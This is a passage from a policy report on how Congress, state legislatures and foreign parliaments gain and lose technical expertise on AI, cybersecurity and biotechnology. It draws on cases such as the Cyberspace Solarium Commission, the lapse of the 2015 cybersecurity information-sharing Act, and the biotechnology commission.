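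Alberts and colleagues credit a budget surplus as well as the programme's record, because the state needed to spend money on something that would not create a yearly cost. Few states will often be in that position. CCST alumni have nevertheless helped start programmes in Washington, Idaho and Massachusetts. The CCST flyer for the 2026 class lists AI and cybersecurity among the subjects fellows can work on.

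### Scientists who win elections

A legislature can also get technical knowledge from its own members. *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, Rutgers University, 2025) found that 231 of 7,523 state legislators had backgrounds in science, engineering or health care in March 2025, down from 309 six months earlier. The count covers only elected members, so it doesn't show whether staff know less.

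The fall since 2024 in the total number of scientists, engineers and health professionals may also be much smaller than it looks. The Rutgers article gives 193 health professionals in one place, but its separate figures for men and women add up to 137. If 193 is correct, the total is 287 instead of 231, and the fall is about 8 percent instead of 25. The number of scientists barely changed, from 74 to 72, while engineers fell from 26 to 22. Together, scientists and engineers hold a little over 1 percent of the seats.

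### Sharing AI bills between states

By mid-2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer. Often only one or two people in a legislature lead the work, and some of them have started pooling what they know.

The largest such effort is the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Connecticut state senator James Maroney started it in 2023 with more than 60 lawmakers, Pluribus News reported. By October 2024 it had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to its host, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets over 90 percent of its money from the private sector. Legislative staff could also join. Outside experts spoke at open sessions, and only lawmakers and staff attended closed ones. In an open letter published by IAPP, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the group promised draft model bills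 for 2025, though members did not have to endorse each other's drafts.

The forum stopped hosting the group in February 2025, after opponents of state AI laws accused it of partisanship and of importing European-style regulation. The forum denied this but withdrew to protect its reputation for neutrality. The group continued, and in May it was seeking Republican support against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). That September, Princeton University opened an invitation-only forum where state legislators and their staff can discuss AI with researchers. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes its rules.

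Nine Democratic legislators from seven states share bill text and compare what lobbyists tell them in a private chat called Frontier AI Legislators, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, started the chat after noticing that lobbyists sometimes said different things in different states.

Bores also sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models. The sponsors thought its section on outside audits had become too weak. Other members of the chat feared that companies would treat that version as the most any state could ask for, so the sponsors removed the section and saved the idea for another bill. In 2026 Illinois passed what Senator Wiener's office calls the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The rest of the Illinois bill follows the California and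 New York laws closely, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that speaks for startups and dislikes the result.

Anyone can copy a statute, which is an easy way to borrow another state's expertise. But a reader can't tell from the text of the New York law why it has no audit section. Only the people who took part in the conversation, or someone they told, would know that. At least two of the nine members were running for national office in March 2026, and when such people leave, their explanations may be lost.

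A second group is less limited by party. Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025) announced a task force of six Democrats and six Republicans, including Bores. NCSL is a steadier channel because its own employees track legislation in every state. NCSL reports that they answered 2,661 research requests from legislators, staff and others in 2024. Governors are organising too, and in October 2026 Wes Moore of Maryland announced a bipartisan group to develop an AI framework (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Governors can draw on whole agencies, so a legislature with few staff may end up working from the governor's text.

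### The British and German offices

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989. Its advisers work for Parliament and don't lose their jobs when the government changes. Doctoral students join them for about three months, usually funded by a research council or scientific society. A board of MPs, members of the House of Lords and outside experts oversees the choice of subjects. POST mostly writes short briefings that set out the evidence without recommending a policy, including an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI's policy implications the following month.

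The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, or TAB, has worked for the federal parliament since 1990, but its researchers are not parliamentary employees. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the office under a contract that comes up for renewal every few years. Committees and party groups propose subjects, and the Bundestag's research committee chooses among them. Minority parties can therefore request studies, which ordinary members of Congress could not do at the American office. The institute also has other work, so a researcher's career need not depend entirely on the Bundestag.

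TAB's study of generative AI came six months after the launch of ChatGPT and made Germany one of the first countries with a parliamentary study of the subject, according to Transformer. It was a background paper, so it is fairer to compare it with the American office's shorter papers than with its 18-month assessments. Its speed still suggests that a permanent office can respond to a sudden development without first recruiting people who understand it.

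Congress could copy either office's structure, but it would need the office to do more. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that civil servants play a larger part in making policy in parliamentary systems. In Britain and Germany the government writes most of the bills that become law, so ministries can hold much of the technical knowledge. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, from the usual civil service pay limits to attract experts. It also brings people from industry into the science and technology department for a year at a time.

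Britain and Germany can therefore draft an AI law even if POST and TAB stay small. A congressional committee that lost its AI specialist could ask an agency for help but would still have to write the bill. Ministries are less help to a parliament that wants to check the government's work. Officials at the AI Security Institute answer to a minister, so an MP who doubts their findings faces the same problem as a committee that borrows an agency's employee to oversee the agency.

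## How did Congress learn cybersecurity, and what did it keep?

Congress learned about cybersecurity in two ways. Between 2012 and 2015, a few committees worked on one idea until it became law. From 2019, Congress relied on a temporary body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which drafted bills and gave advice. Most of the legislators behind both efforts have since left Congress, and the 2015 law reached its expiry date in September 2025.

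### From the 2012 bill to the 2015 Act

The Senate's Cybersecurity Act of 2012 would have set security standards for companies that run power grids, water systems and other essential services. It would also have protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats. Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, who led the Senate Homeland Security Committee, sponsored the bill with Dianne Feinstein, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Carper. Business groups opposed the standards even after the sponsors made them voluntary, and the bill twice fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

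The information-sharing part survived. Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had also introduced it as a separate bill in 2012. Her committee approved a new version in 2014, but the full Senate never voted on it. The committee approved another in 2015, after Republicans had won the Senate and Richard Burr had replaced her as chair. Feinstein stayed on as vice chair and sponsored the bill with him. The Senate passed it 74 to 21, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Passes Landmark Cybersecurity Bill* (2015).

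Lieberman and Rockefeller had retired by then, so the subject might have faded if no committees besides Homeland Security and Commerce had worked on it. Carper was still in the Senate, as the senior Democrat on Homeland Security. After the vote, the homeland security secretary thanked him, Feinstein and the Republican chairs of their committees, according to Intelligence Community News' *Intel, homeland security leaders react to Senate passage of cybersecurity bill*. Aides did most of the drafting, but members are easier to trace because their names are on the bills.

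Knowledge of the subject had also spread well beyond the Senate. Members introduced five information-sharing bills in the 2015–16 Congress, and the White House sent its own proposal. The House passed two of the bills in one week in April 2015 and then combined them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (2015). By then, losing any one aide would have done much less damage than in 2012.

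The sponsors dropped the standards but kept the argument that companies would share more information if the law protected them. The Intelligence Committee stressed in its report on the bill that sharing would be voluntary. Congress returned to mandatory rules in 2022, when it required operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government.

Under the 2015 Act, companies may share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with one another and with the government. They must remove personal data first. In return, the Act protects them from lawsuits and antitrust cases over the sharing and exempts the information from public disclosure laws (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

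Privacy was the main worry in 2015. Senators Jeff Flake and Al Franken proposed ending the law after six years, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2015). Congress set it to expire after about ten years, which Lawfare (2025) attributes to concern about the law's powers.

### How the Solarium Commission worked

The US government has set up more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), a study of the Solarium Commission by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary, independent group that Congress sets up to advise it, with legislators choosing at least some members. A commission can't make anyone act on its report. To get a recommendation into law, it has to find people who know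 the subject, get them to agree on something specific, and persuade a legislator with influence over a suitable bill to include it.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the annual defence policy law, created the Solarium Commission. It was named after a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies against the Soviet Union. The same law set up a commission on AI, and Congress later created one on biotechnology.

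The Solarium Commission had 14 members. Four were sitting legislators, one from each party in each chamber. They were Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin. King and Gallagher were co-chairs. Four more members were executive branch officials, and party leaders in Congress chose the other six from outside government.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was unusual among congressional commissions because serving executive branch officials sat on it. Suzanne Spaulding, an outside member, told FDD that administrations normally see a commission's report only when it is finished, then take months to review it and run out of time to act. But the officials weren't free to speak as independent experts. The Justice Department's *Executive Branch Participation in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* advised that they should act with one voice, under the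 executive's supervision, because the commission belonged to the legislative branch. They could warn the commission that an agency would resist an idea, but what they said might not have been their own opinion.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission could afford its large staff because agencies paid some of their salaries. It could spend up to $4 million, and the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had to lend it staff for free, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020). Think tanks and universities supplied other staff. CSC 2.0, the commission's successor, lists 42 former staff, including two volunteer interns. They didn't all serve at once, but $4 million split among them would have come to about $95,000 each for the whole project, before other expenses.

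Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, ran the staff. He had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defence bill, so he knew how provisions get into it. He told FDD that many commissions take 12 to 18 months to set up, and that it should take two.

Staff worked in three task forces, with a fourth group for subjects such as election security that didn't fit elsewhere. They conducted more than 300 interviews, and each task force then tested its strategy against imaginary cyberattacks in front of commissioners and outside experts. Montgomery estimated that 30 percent of the recommendations came out of meetings with industry and other outsiders. That would be about 25 of the 82 in the March 2020 report. The commission listened to outsiders, but this also gave companies an early influence on rules that would apply to them.

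### Ready-made bills

The commission's staff turned 54 of the 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of bill text. The Congressional Research Service thought nearly 50 recommendations might need legislation, so the drafts covered roughly everything Congress would have to pass. Defense Daily's *Cyberspace Commission Staff Publishes Legislative Proposals To Help With Recommendations* reported that the commission sent the drafts to the staff of the relevant committees.

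A committee aide who receives draft legislation can start negotiating over it the same day, while one who receives a recommendation first has to work out which statute to amend, which agency should act and who will object. For an aide who covers several subjects and has been in the job for two years, a draft probably helps more than another briefing would.

Some of the commission's members also sat on relevant committees. Langevin chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that dealt with cybersecurity, the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, and King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The subcommittee's record of its hearing on the report lists King and Gallagher, who was also a member of the subcommittee, among the witnesses. This overlap got the recommendations a hearing quickly, but the hearing was not very sceptical.

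Congress passes a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year. In 2020 the commission's drafts were more useful than usual because the pandemic kept lobbyists from working normally. Montgomery recalled that "people who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff". The act for fiscal 2021, passed nine months after the commission reported, contained 22 of its provisions. One created the post of National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity across the government.

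Other commissions could copy the practice of drafting bill text, but not the timing. Cybersecurity also divided the parties less than most subjects do. FDD's study relies on interviews with the commission's staff and the members' aides, who are likely to credit their own methods. Nobody seems to have compared the fate of the 54 recommendations with bill text to that of the 28 without it. That would be a better test, although the commission probably drafted text for the recommendations it thought Congress could pass.

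### How many recommendations took effect

The commission's mandate ended in December 2021. Its staff and members had already planned a successor, CSC 2.0, which has graded progress every year since. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) gives its results as percentages, which the table converts into counts out of the original 82 recommendations.

| Year | Fully implemented | Partly or nearly | On track | Little progress or serious barriers |
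|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 11 |

"Implemented" covers executive orders and other definite actions as well as laws. The firmest count for legislation is the 22 provisions in the 2021 defence act, though Congress has passed others since. CSC 2.0 is also assessing the work of its own commission.

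FDD describes the commission as unusually successful because 58 percent of the Solarium recommendations were wholly or partly implemented within two years. It compares this with Jordan Tama's study of 51 national security commissions, in which those that didn't follow a crisis had about 31 percent of their recommendations fully adopted. But only 25 of Solarium's 82 recommendations, or 30 percent, were fully implemented within two years, which is about average on Tama's measure. That share rose to 48 percent in 2024, then fell to 35. Tama may have defined full adoption differently or measured it at another point, so the comparison is loose either way.

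About three-quarters of the recommendations had been at least partly implemented in 2024, but the share had fallen to 70 percent by 2025. FDD gives the three-quarters figure for 2025.

The fall in 2025 came mostly from executive branch decisions. The Trump administration closed the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, an intelligence office that the Biden administration had re-established. It also shrank the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency, and abolished a council that gave companies legal protection when they talked to the government. Ma reports that companies running essential services have since pulled back from working with the government.

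Creating an office by statute seems to protect its existence better than its staff. The National Cyber Director's office, which Congress created by law, survived the change of president, and the Senate confirmed its third director in August 2025. CISA also exists by law, but the administration still cut its workforce.

Congress kept the laws that came out of the commission but gained no permanent staff, because it never took up the two recommendations that would have done most to change its own expertise. The commission wanted each chamber to have a single cybersecurity committee with specialist staff, and it wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Ma sees no appetite in Congress for the committees, which would take power from existing chairs, and considers GAO and CRS an inadequate substitute for the office.

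### Where the people went

Three of the four legislators on the commission have left Congress. Langevin retired in January 2023, and Sasse resigned the same month to run the University of Florida. Gallagher resigned in 2024 and joined Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. King is still in the Senate.

Chris Inglis, one of the outside commissioners, became the first National Cyber Director. Langevin's chief of staff, Nick Leiserson, went to work in the same office. According to CSC 2.0's list of advisers, Robert Morgus, who led a task force, works at an energy company, and David Simon, who was chief counsel for cybersecurity, works at a large law firm. Others are at military colleges. King is the only person on the list who works in Congress.

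Most of them kept working on cybersecurity after leaving Congress or the commission. Montgomery runs CSC 2.0 from FDD. King, Gallagher, Langevin and Montgomery were due to speak at the launch of CSC 2.0's annual progress report in October 2025, according to CSC 2.0. Leiserson co-wrote with Montgomery in November 2025, and Langevin did the same in January 2026, according to FDD's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*.

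An aide who joined a committee last year can therefore still find out why the commission worded a recommendation as it did by phoning the person who led the drafting. The commission's knowledge has lasted well by congressional standards, but keeping it available depends on a private think tank and a few people's continued interest, and Congress has no equivalent source of its own.

CSC 2.0 also has to raise its own money. Montgomery told CyberScoop that he wasn't worried about donors influencing the agenda because it was already set. That is a fair answer for the original recommendations but a weaker one for new work, and Gallagher expected the project to explore new issues, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission to Continue Work as Nonprofit Organization*. Montgomery also said that CSC 2.0 wouldn't lobby for the remaining recommendations but would give draft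 bills to legislators who wanted them. Those legislators get free expert help, but it raises the same doubts about funders as privately paid fellows do.

### The 2015 Act expires

Congress had ten years to review the Act before it was due to expire. Congress missed the deadline, then renewed the law for short periods by attaching it to spending bills.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
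| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired as a government shutdown began | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it in a stopgap spending law | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renewed it after a lapse of a few days, and covered the earlier gap retroactively | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Another stopgap extended it | 11 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2026 | House members introduced a further stopgap | 19 March 2027, if it passes |

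The dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) and Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* (2026). Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

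The lapses seem to have done less damage than the industry feared. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that were considering joining in. He was more concerned that CISA was sending out fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding.

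### Lost expertise or a political fight?

By the time the Act expired, few of the senators who had led its passage were still in office. Burr retired in January 2023, Feinstein died that September, and Carper retired in January 2025. If Congress had forgotten how the law worked, we might expect late or badly drafted bills, or a committee that didn't know the Act needed renewing.

Congress had several serious bills to renew the Act. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a ten-year renewal with some changes. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035. The Trump administration and business groups also wanted a ten-year renewal.

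The main obstacle to renewal was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he cancelled a meeting at which Peters expected the committee to consider the renewal, and refused to support a long extension without an amendment on free speech. The amendment would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post. Paul was angry about CISA's work under President Biden on posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

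The agency and the 2015 Act share the initials CISA, and Tews (2025), in *Will Congress Allow One of the Nation's Critical Cybersecurity Laws to Lapse?*, argues that renewal stalled because politicians confused the two. Peters has accused Paul of making this mistake. Two of the renewal bills would rename the law, possibly for this reason. Tews, who supports the Act, also wrongly described it as inactive in December 2025, five weeks after Congress had revived it.

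Confusion may have reduced support for the Act, but it's an unlikely reason for Paul's position. He has had the amendment for more than two years, and his demand makes sense for someone who knows exactly what the Act does. Companies and the administration both want the Act renewed, so its renewal is useful for bargaining over something else. An experienced aide who explained the difference between the law and the agency to him probably wouldn't change his position.

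The law's expiry date allowed a chairman to hold up its renewal over an unrelated dispute. Congress included the date because of fears about privacy. Inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal data in violation of the Act, so a review confined to privacy could have been short.

Loss of expertise is a better explanation for why the Act's text is out of date, but only a partial one. The definitions don't explicitly cover the systems that control pipelines and dams, or routers and similar devices at the edge of a network. The Act doesn't address AI, and the short renewals changed only the expiration date. Daniel wants the law to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers, though he thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. The Congressional Research Service set out the main gaps for members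 in May 2026, so the knowledge was available to anyone in Congress who asked. Daniel thinks the dispute over renewal has distracted people from other cybersecurity questions, so it probably caused some of the delay in updating the text.

Losing Feinstein and Burr's knowledge of how to get this bill through the Senate may have mattered more, though it was less visible. They did it from the Intelligence Committee, which Paul doesn't chair. Senators with their experience and standing might have found another route around him in 2025, or offered him something he wanted, though no record can show what they would have done.

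Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, which will partly test the political explanation. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's renewal bills, is expected to replace Paul as chair. Peters is retiring, and many of the committee's staff will change along with the majority, so the committee may have less experience with the Act than it had in 2025. If it approves a long renewal quickly despite that, the political explanation will look even stronger. Paul can still object on the Senate floor, but he will no longer decide what the committee considers.

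## How did Congress learn biotechnology, and what did it keep?

Congress has made two concentrated efforts to understand biotechnology. In 1977 and 1978, its committees tried to write safety rules for recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, but no bill became law. In 2021, Congress created a temporary advisory commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which closes at the end of 2026. Congress has enacted about half of the commission's recommendations, at least in part. Between the two efforts, much of the government's working knowledge of biotechnology was at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, rather than in Congress.

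### Safety rules for some laboratories

In the early 1970s biologists learned to put a piece of DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium. Some worried that they might accidentally make a harmful strain. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, in California, called for strict self-governance until they understood the risks better, and NIH turned their principles into guidelines the following year. The guidelines required the most secure type of laboratory, called P4, for the riskiest experiments. Researchers also had to use weakened strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977).

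The NIH guidelines applied only to government-funded research, so a drug company could do the same experiments under no rules. Cities could also make their own rules. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the research for seven months before a citizens' board recommended allowing it under the guidelines. Critics of industry wanted a law that covered companies, while Harvard wanted one that overrode local rules.

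By March 1977 nearly everyone expected a federal law. A committee of federal agencies had reviewed existing statutes and agreed that Congress needed to pass a new one. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, held a hearing on three bills that month. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, was the first witness (House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). A subcommittee of the House science committee held another 12 days of hearings between March and September, published as *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1977).

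Congress therefore got much of its advice from the agency that funded the research and from the scientists who did it. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that NIH was not accountable to the public. Congress had created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get more independent advice, but in 1977 the office was in too much turmoil to provide it.

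### Why no bill passed

While Congress was still drafting legislation, researchers who had first raised the alarm came to think that they could do the work safely, and they campaigned against the strictest provisions, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission, six of whose members would not be biologists. In June 1977, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason opinion piece firmly on the scientists' side.

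Burke Zimmerman, who worked for Rogers's subcommittee, gave a different explanation in early 1978. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo introducing a simpler bill, he wrote that the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed on the substance, that everyone should have to follow the NIH guidelines. He said the 1977 bills stalled because they had so much administrative detail that members buried them in amendments. He blamed the outside opposition mostly on scientists who did not understand administrative law. Zimmerman was defending his own subcommittee's work, and he gave little weight to the scientists' strongest argument, that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

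Zimmerman's memo is still a good example of what an expert committee aide does. A law applying the guidelines to everyone could not simply say so, because NIH enforced them through its grants and a company without a grant had nothing to lose. The law also needed powers of inspection, court orders and fines, which the draft set at $5,000.

Even defining recombinant DNA was difficult. If the law's definition left out harmless experiments, the federal override would not cover them, and states and cities could regulate them. If the law adopted whatever definition NIH was using, the administration could change the law's scope at will. Zimmerman's answer was to write a broad definition into the law and let the health secretary exempt safe experiments. Getting this right took knowledge of both the law and which experiments were safe.

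The new bill would have lasted two years and set up a study commission on genetic manipulation. It grew out of informal talks in December 1977 between congressional staff and officials, including Fredrickson, who personally endorsed it. Zimmerman correctly expected the main fight to be over local rules.

Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Representative Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Committee staff told Chira that the draft had procedural errors, and Rogers produced a replacement with a strong federal override of local rules. Kennedy wanted communities to be free to set stricter rules. By June 1978 the House bill had left committee, but aides doubted that Kennedy's would pass the Senate without some form of override.

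In May 1978, Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III also asked the health secretary to regulate recombinant DNA without new legislation. They wanted him to use Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the secretary make rules to stop the spread of communicable disease. The department replied that this might exceed the secretary's authority. Zimmerman thought it would work legally but set a bad precedent. The secretary did not use the section, and the bills died when that Congress ended. Rogers retired at the same time.

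Staff turnover does not explain this failure, because Rogers, Kennedy and Zimmerman all worked on the subject from one year to the next. The fear that had made a law seem urgent faded before they could settle who should have the final say over local laboratories.

### NIH keeps the subject

The NIH guidelines did much of what the law would have done. Other federal agencies adopted them, and they influenced private companies, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. As evidence of safety accumulated, NIH loosened them by exempting some experiments and moving more decisions to local committees.

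The guidelines had no authority over privately funded research, but they still influenced companies. Herbert Boyer, a founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, wanted to make human insulin in bacteria without working in a P4 laboratory. The guidelines dealt with the risks of moving unknown fragments of natural DNA, so in 1977 he arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Regulators considered using an artificial gene safer.

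NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advised on the guidelines, continued after the dispute ended. When worries about laboratory accidents eased, it agreed to review proposals to transfer DNA into patients, and NIH published a plan for these reviews in January 1984 (*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The committee could take on human gene therapy without a new law from Congress.

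But biotechnology soon involved several agencies, and NIH could not coordinate them all. The White House tried to do so through a Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee. Mervis reports in *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* that critics accused the committee of intruding on the agencies' authority and hiding its work from the public.

Congress sometimes intervened, usually by attaching conditions to funding. In December 2015 a provision in a spending law blocked treatments that would change the DNA patients pass on to their children. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) treats the provision as the latest of several cases in which legislators cut short a public debate about a new science.

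### The Office of Technology Assessment's genetics reports

OTA recovered from its troubles and wrote about genetics throughout the 1980s. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) covered engineered microbes, plants and animals, and *Mapping Our Genes* (1988) examined plans to map the human genome. *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984) compared American companies with their foreign rivals and found that the United States was ahead and that Japan was its most serious competitor.

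The reports gave committees the kind of neutral survey they had lacked in 1977. Their effect is harder to show, because they made no recommendations, so a committee that acted on one had no reason to credit it. The reports are still available, but the people who wrote them left Congress's service when the office closed in 1995.

### A commission for the Defense Department

The second effort began in the armed services committees. The founding law, reprinted in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (U.S. Congress, 2023), required the commission to study biotechnology as it affected the Defense Department. The leaders of the two armed services committees chose eight of the 12 members, including four legislators, and party leaders chose the other four. Agencies could lend the commission staff for free. It could accept donated services but not money.

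Any appointment not made within 45 days of the commission's creation was lost. The commission now has 11 members. Senator Todd Young chairs it, and the other legislators are Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The outside members include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Paul Arcangeli, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee (NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*).

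The final report, in April 2025, covered much more than defence. It made 49 recommendations and warned that the United States had about three years to avoid falling behind China, perhaps permanently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), the commission's report called for a White House coordination office, simpler regulation, better protection of American biological data and at least $15 billion of spending over five years.

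Some of the commission's report was already out of date, since a coordination office would now have fewer experts to coordinate. The commission finished writing in 2024, before the Trump administration froze research grants, cut NIH's own laboratories and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff (BioCentury, *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*, 2025).

### What became law

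By 1 August 2026 Congress had enacted 26 provisions that reflected 25 (51 percent) of the biotechnology commission's recommendations "either in full or in part", according to NSCEB (2026). The cybersecurity commission's share after two years was slightly higher, but it included executive orders. The biotechnology commission did its own count, which does not separate full adoption from partial.

The table shows what happened to some of the main measures the commission proposed or backed. It draws on NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), Pandora Report (2025), McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (2025) and an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026).

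| Measure | Progress |
|---|---|
| Defense Department proposals from May 2024 | Enacted in December 2024 |
| BIOSECURE Act, which keeps federal contracts and funding from certain foreign biotechnology suppliers | Enacted in December 2025 |
| Biotechnology Management Office in the Defense Department | Enacted in December 2025 |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House | Senate hearing in March 2026, House amendment drafted in June |
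| Science adviser's office for Congress | Draft bill published in 2026 |

All the enacted measures in the table passed in the annual defence policy acts. The commission was not solely responsible for them. Members had introduced the BIOSECURE Act in the previous Congress. It failed then, partly because of worries that the companies it targeted would have no fair way to contest their treatment. Some of the commission's ideas became law months before its final report.

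The coordination office, which the commission listed first, has been harder to pass. It would affect many agencies outside defence, and the Senate bill went to the health committee. Young, Padilla, Bice and Khanna can promote it there, but the commission's closest allies are on the armed services committees.

The next defence act may also require the Defense Department to assess the biological risks of AI models and bar it from buying models that fall short. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with these provisions in June (NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026)).

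### Twelve more weeks

The founding law required the commission to close 18 months after its final report, which set the closing date at 8 October 2026. NSCEB's *Latest Work* shows that it was still publishing in November, and the commission now gives its closing date as 31 December, so Congress has apparently extended its term by about 12 weeks.

A 2024 House bill, the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act*, proposed exactly that date. The bill did not pass, according to the *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, so the change probably came through another law. Nobody seems to have published a reason for the new date, but it may have been meant to preserve the original 18 months of follow-up. The bill would also have given the commission until about July 2025 to report, and 18 months after that is January 2027. The commission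 then reported early enough to gain some extra time.

The commission will close three days before the current Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their unpassed bills without its staff. In September the commission asked the organisations that support it to plan something new for 2027. Young and Padilla will also remain in the Senate, as their terms run until January 2029. The biotechnology commission has kept more of its legislators than the cybersecurity commission, which has only Senator King left.

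### Advice for Congress itself

The commission also wanted Congress to rebuild its own expertise. NSCEB's *Equip the U.S. Government with Necessary Biotechnology Resources and Expertise* traces the decline in that expertise to the closure of OTA. It recommends better pay for specialists at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), at least 50 more scientists and engineers for the technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and rotations in Congress for biotechnology experts from agencies.

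NSCEB's draft *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a small office under a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The office would brief members monthly, help committees recruit specialists and keep a database of fellows and fellowship candidates. It could also lend its experts to committees. The advisor would serve a renewable five-year term and have to come from CRS or GAO, with a deputy from the other agency. This would put people who already know Congress in charge, but it would rule out any scientist who has not worked for either agency.

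The draft gives the adviser little protection from dismissal, because either chamber could act alone. A new House majority that distrusted the office could remove its head without the Senate's agreement. The clause headed "initial appointment" also gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser, when it should plainly refer to the one on appointing the adviser. Committee staff found procedural errors in Harvard's draft in 1978, and committee staff or the House's lawyers would have to catch this one.

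### What carried over

Very little of Congress's own knowledge seems to have passed directly from the first effort to the second. The best candidate for a personal link is Henry Waxman, who attended Rogers's hearing in March 1977, took over the subcommittee in 1979 and stayed in the House until January 2015. But he left seven years before the commission began work, and he had spent his career on health and energy, not defence.

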